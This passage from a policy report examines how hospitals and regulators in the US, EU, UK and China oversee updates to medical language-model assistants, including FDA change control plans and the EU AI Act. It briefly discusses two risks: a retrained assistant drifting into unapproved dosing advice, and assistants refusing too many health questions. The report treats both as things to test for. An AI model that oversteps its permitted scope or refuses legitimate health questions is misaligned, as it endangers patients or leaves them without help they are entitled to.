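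None of the four pilots involved a chatbot for patients, but the same kind of records could help a pharmacy compare versions of one, trace a complaint, choose cases for retraining and build tests from real questions. Such records couldn't prove that advice caused an outcome, and a hospital's log wouldn't include what patients ask a consumer chatbot at home.

Keeping full records poses a considerable privacy risk, because each one links a patient's identity to her question, the answer and what happened to her, which is much of what de-identification tries to separate. Noori and colleagues warn that detailed records could also help attackers with membership inference. They suggest strict access controls, and storing pointers to the medical chart instead of copying its contents. Hospitals could keep full records during pilots and after major updates, and only samples or summaries at other times.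 But if they sample only cases already flagged as risky, they will miss errors in conversations that looked routine.

### What a hospital that buys a model can do

A hospital that rents its assistant needs the supplier's cooperation for most of these steps. Suppliers can also update a model without notice, so *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) recommends that buyers define how the model must behave, test it separately for each type of risk and block any update that fails. In the paper's exploratory tests, checks on specific risks found declines that overall scores missed.

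The hospital has the most bargaining power before it signs. It could ask for:

- advance notice of every change, including changes to instructions, sources and safety filters
- a fixed version that changes only when the hospital agrees
- access to the earlier version for an agreed period, such as six months
- time to test each candidate on the hospital's own cases
- a ban on keeping patients' data or training on it without permission

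Workum and colleagues recommend the last of these. They also advise hospitals to keep older versions available and to be able to switch to another model. Penda designed its tool to work with any general model, which makes switching easier. The hospital in Yuksel's study runs an open-weight model on its own computers, so no outside supplier can change the weights. But a fixed version still goes out of date, and the hospital has to do more of the maintenance itself.

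Someone also needs the authority to turn the assistant off. A brief from the American Medical Association gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations separate responsibilities for clinical AI (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). *Ethical Governance of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang and Xu, 2026) argues that hospitals should set clear routes for reporting harmful answers and make named people or committees responsible for them. If a nurse learns at 2 a.m. that the assistant has told a patient with a swollen lip to wait until Monday, she should know whom to call, and that person should be able to switch to the old version without first asking the supplier. The hospital can then report the error to ECRI, a patient-safety organisation that in August opened its reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands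 reporting network to AI errors*), since other hospitals may be using the same version.

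## What do regulators require when a medical model changes?

Most of the tests described so far are voluntary. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can demand evidence about an update only if the assistant is a medical device. Most assistants that patients use either fall outside that category or do things the agency has chosen not to police. The rules on updates to regulated devices are more developed, and makers can get certain future changes approved in advance.

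### When is an assistant a medical device?

Under US law, a device is a product intended for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, including some software. Intended use matters more than the technology, and the FDA judges intended use largely from what the maker claims. In 2016 Congress excluded some health software from the definition. Two exclusions matter for assistants, and the FDA revised its guidance on both in January 2026.

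One exemption covers software that supports health professionals, if it meets four criteria in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software can't analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. It has to work from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and lab results. It has to inform a professional's decision without directing it, and the professional has to be able to check the reasons for each recommendation. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules when the software recommends a single option because only one is clinically appropriate. Software for urgent decisions, such as an alert for a possible stroke, is still a device because the doctor has too little time to check it.

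This exclusion doesn't cover software for patients. The FDA considers software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers to be a device. An assistant that tells a doctor lisinopril may be causing a cough, and shows its sources, can qualify for the exclusion, but if it tells the patient the same thing, it is probably a device.

The FDA often doesn't regulate such software. Its older policy on mobile apps lists symptom checkers among the products it doesn't intend to regulate, provided they only suggest possible conditions and advise people when to see a doctor.

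The other exclusion is for wellness products. Under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), an app can track sleep or exercise and suggest seeing a professional when a reading is outside the usual range. It loses the exclusion if it names a disease in that notice, calls the reading abnormal or guides treatment.

| What the assistant does | Likely position in the US |
| --- | --- |
| Suggests a walk to someone who wants to sleep better | Wellness product, not regulated |
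| Shows a doctor possible causes of a cough, with sources | Not a device if it meets all four criteria |
| Gives a patient possible causes and says when to see a doctor | Probably a device, but the FDA may not enforce its rules |
| Tells a patient how to change her insulin dose | A regulated device |

A general chatbot may do all four in one evening. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that commercial chatbots don't currently fall under the FDA's purview. OpenAI, for example, says ChatGPT's health features aren't intended for diagnosis or treatment. People use them for both, but device law relies heavily on a company's stated purpose.

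The FDA issued the January guidance without first asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size. In August it asked for comments on a discussion paper about generative AI, but the paper doesn't settle which generative AI products are devices, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA's web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance, so the January documents still apply.

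### Approving changes in advance

The maker of a regulated device normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A model retrained every quarter could therefore need four reviews a year. The maker can avoid this by submitting a predetermined change control plan with the device. The FDA reviews both together, and the maker can then make any change that follows the plan without applying again. The FDA accepted the first such plans in 2020, and Congress wrote them into law in 2022.

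The FDA's guidance on these plans, which it finalised in December 2024, sets out three parts:

1. **Planned changes.** The maker lists the specific changes it expects to make.
2. **Test method.** For each change, the maker describes how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks fixed in advance.
3. **Impact assessment.** The maker sets out the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes might affect one another, and how the tests control the risks.

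A plan can't cover a major change in intended use, which still needs a new application. For example, a maker couldn't use a plan to turn a cough assistant into one that prescribes. A change that fails its tests can't go ahead under the plan either.

The 2022 law also limits bio-creep between products. Many new devices reach the US market after their makers show that the devices are substantially equivalent to older ones. If the older device has a change plan, the new device's maker must compare the new device with the version the FDA reviewed, not a version the older device's maker changed later.

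### Does any language-model device have a plan?

The FDA's database records an authorised change control plan for UpDoc, an app that uses a language model. The app gives adults with type 2 diabetes insulin instructions based on a treatment plan set by their own clinician, and the model doesn't decide the treatment. The FDA cleared UpDoc as a drug dose calculator on 23 December 2025.

According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, UpDoc uses a language model to talk with the patient and a fixed algorithm to calculate the dose. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* explains that clinicians set the glucose targets and safety rules.

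The company calls UpDoc the first FDA-cleared software with patient-facing language models. But in September a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component and none that used generative AI. Officials may be classifying UpDoc by its dosing algorithm rather than its language models. Either way, the FDA hasn't yet approved a change plan for a device whose language model makes the medical judgement.

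### A plan for a symptom assistant

Suppose a company has a regulated assistant for adults with a cough. It asks questions in English, then advises self-care, a visit to a pharmacist or doctor, or emergency help. The company wants to retrain it every quarter on its interaction logs. Its plan might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Part | What the company would commit to |
| --- | --- |
| Planned change 1 | Fine-tune the same base model on up to 5,000 new conversations with answers corrected by clinicians, so that it asks better follow-up questions |
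| Planned change 2 | Update the drug reference when a label or guideline changes |
| Not covered | Children, other symptoms, other languages, advice on doses, a new base model |
| Test method | Try each version on 1,000 emergencies and 2,000 ordinary coughs kept out of training, with independent clinicians marking the answers |
| Pass marks | No more than 4 missed emergencies, no more than 100 ordinary coughs sent to hospital, and no meaningful loss in any patient group against the current version or the one the FDA reviewed |
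| Impact assessment | Better questions should catch more coughs caused by medicines, but extra questions could delay an emergency warning, so the test also counts the messages before each warning |

The limit of 4 missed emergencies comes from a target of missing fewer than 1 in 100. A version with a true miss rate of exactly 1 in 100 would have only about a 3% chance of passing. With 300 emergencies instead of 1,000, the company would have to allow no misses to get similar assurance. A good update that misses only 1 emergency in 500 would then fail about 45% of the time, compared with about 5% in the test with 1,000.

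### Where open-ended text makes the plan hard to write

The first difficulty is describing the change. A company whose software finds nodules on scans can plan to improve one measurement. The cough assistant's company can specify its training data but can't predict every answer that fine-tuning will affect, so its plan also has to include tests of answers that nobody meant to change.

Marking the answers is also hard. "You could see a doctor if it doesn't settle" might count as a referral or as self-care, so the plan needs a rule for such answers before the first retraining. If a language model does the marking, the company has to keep that model fixed too. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, criticises the FDA's discussion paper for not explaining how makers should write the design requirements that pass marks are based on.

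Patients won't stay within the intended use either. A woman who asks about her cough may go on to ask whether she can halve her lisinopril. If the retrained model starts answering such questions, the assistant is giving dosing advice, which the plan excludes, even though nobody decided that it should. The company needs test conversations that drift out of scope like this. It also has to check that the assistant doesn't refuse too much.

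Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes ten kinds of test that the FDA is considering. Several would help assess a changed assistant by checking how quickly it recognises an emergency, whether it stays within its role, and whether its answers remain sound when a patient rephrases a question. After a change, the maker could repeat these tests and compare the results with those from before launch.

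The FDA is also considering ranking these devices by risk, based on how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Software that tells someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital would rank high, even though it only gives information. Adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't lower its ranking. The cough assistant's emergency advice would probably rank high too, and its maker should expect to need more evidence for each change.

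The plan also fails if the supplier replaces the base model, because the company promised to fine-tune the same one. The FDA has asked how device makers could detect and respond to such changes, for example through contracts. It has also suggested that suppliers could voluntarily file confidential details of their models, including commitments to give notice of updates. A supplier that earns little from medical devices may see no reason to file them.

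### The European Union

The EU has two overlapping sets of rules. Its medical device law covers software that the maker intends for a medical purpose, and excludes general-purpose and wellness software. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The AI Act, passed in 2024, classes AI devices that need this assessment as high-risk and adds further duties. A symptom assistant sold as a medical product would usually fall under both laws.

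Article 15(4) of the AI Act covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release, where a model's mistakes can return as its training data. Makers of these systems must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take measures against any such feedback loops. For the cough assistant, this could mean having clinicians correct its old answers before the makers train it on them.

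It isn't clear whether the duty covers a model retrained once a quarter. The recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, describe adaptive systems as ones that can change while in use. A company could argue that its model doesn't continue to learn because it is fixed between releases. But quarterly retraining can pass mistakes from one version to the next just as easily as continuous learning can, and this reading would exclude the way most developers update their models.

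Article 43(4) of the Act resembles the American plan. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but if the system continues to learn, changes that the maker set out at the first assessment and recorded in the technical file don't count as one. The quarterly model may get similar treatment under Article 3(23), which excludes changes planned in the first assessment from the definition of a substantial modification.

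Makers who meet the AI Act's test must still comply with the device law, which requires them to tell their notified body about substantial changes and sometimes to get its approval first. Ardic and Dinc describe the two laws as complementary and advise makers to build the AI Act's requirements into their existing device procedures. The monitoring that the device law already requires after a product goes on sale could provide evidence for both laws. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the device law that would let makers agree on a change plan with their notified body.

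After the 2026 amendments, the AI Act's high-risk duties apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned. For another group of high-risk systems, including software for emergency patient triage, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly after the relevant date. An assistant launched in 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years, until an update changes its design significantly.

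### The United Kingdom, China and the WHO

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also first considers a product's intended purpose. In 2023 it said that a general language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims, but that one adapted for medical use probably is. The agency is reforming its rules through its Software and AI as a Medical Device Change Programme, and it runs the AI Airlock, where companies test products alongside regulators. In 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on regulating AI in healthcare.

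The MHRA, the British regulator, published principles for change plans with the American and Canadian regulators in 2023. Under these principles, plans should be limited to specific changes, based on risk and evidence, open to scrutiny, and maintained throughout the product's life. The principles aren't legally binding, so a British company can't rely on them to skip a required review.

China's device regulator is more specific about retraining. Under its 2022 guidance on AI devices, an update that comes only from new training data counts as major if the model's performance changes by a statistically significant amount, and the maker then has to apply to change the device's registration. The rule could apply even if the model improves, so a maker may have to wait for approval before releasing a correction. The regulator also tells makers to switch off learning while a device is in use.

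Separate Chinese rules from 2022 on online care bar AI software from replacing doctors in diagnosing or treating patients, and bar providers from using AI to generate prescriptions automatically. Apps such as Afu and JD Health's assistant can therefore give information and refer users to doctors, but the rules don't set a test for each new version of the model.

The World Health Organization (WHO) has no power to approve products. Its 2024 guidance on large AI models in health recommended that governments require independent audits after a model is released on a large scale, and that the auditors publish results for different groups of users. Independent audits would address a weakness of change plans, which is that the company usually runs the tests itself. An audit would become out of date at the next update, so governments would have to decide which changes require a new one.

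### Accreditors and Utah's prescribing pilots

American hospitals also answer to accreditors, which inspect the organisation that uses a tool. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the largest of them, published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. The guidance recommends that hospitals check tools locally, monitor them after deployment and report safety problems confidentially. A hospital that followed this advice would be more likely to notice a bad update, but the guidance is voluntary and lets each hospital decide how much to retest.

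Utah has waived some state rules so that AI can prescribe under supervision in limited pilots. The first lets Doctronic's AI renew common medicines for chronic conditions. A second, added in October 2026, lets Nolla Health's AI issue new acne prescriptions from a short list of topical treatments. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a physician approves every prescription for Nolla's first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

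Progress through these stages depends on the number of patients, not the model version. If Nolla replaced its model after the 500th patient, the physicians' earlier reviews would apply to software that was no longer making the decisions. A safer agreement would return the company to the first stage after a major update and to the second after a minor one. It would also have to define "major" and "minor", perhaps by how many of the last 500 decisions the new version would change. Returning to full review seems excessive if it would change 2 of them, but a weekly sample is too little if it would change 50.

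### Does advance approval protect patients?

The main argument for advance approval is speed. The FDA received UpDoc's application on 29 September 2025 and cleared it 85 days later. A company that retrained every quarter and waited that long each time would release each update just as the next one was due, and patients would keep getting advice that the company already knew how to correct. A plan also commits the company in advance to the pass marks its updates must meet.

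Critics object that the company then decides whether it has passed. The FDA reviews the method in advance, but not each result before release. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer interviewed by MedTech Dive, expects the agency to rely heavily on companies to report how their generative AI devices change. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told the same outlet that vendors should make sure their products keep working well, but in her experience they don't always do so.

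*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups also want makers to be responsible for safety and performance, because they consider makers best placed to evaluate their own tools. That is a good reason to make companies pay for the tests, but not to let them judge the results. The FDA's discussion paper suggests that the people who judge test results should be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer. Applying this to every planned update would answer much of the criticism, though it would slow updates somewhat.

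The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, supports this because a study before launch tests only one version. This argument applies well to models that change often, though the change would also save Innolitics's clients money, and patients would bear more of the risk. Lenz adds that the FDA has been reluctant to accept this tradeoff, although its guidance already allows it in some cases.

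RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports ranking devices by risk but warns that a badly calibrated ranking system could delay patients' access to useful tools.

The more serious gap is that these requirements don't cover general chatbots. UpDoc needs the FDA's permission to change software that follows a clinician's own insulin plan, while OpenAI can update ChatGPT without asking the FDA. Owens considers commercial chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

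An outside body could run a fixed set of medical tests on each new version of a widely used chatbot and publish the results. It could use the kinds of test the FDA is considering for devices, without anyone first having to decide whether the chatbot is a device. Regulating every chatbot as a medical device would be heavy-handed, because the same model also writes emails and plans holidays, and its maker may update it every few weeks. Such regulation could also lead companies to make their chatbots refuse all health questions, which would hurt people who have no doctor to ask.
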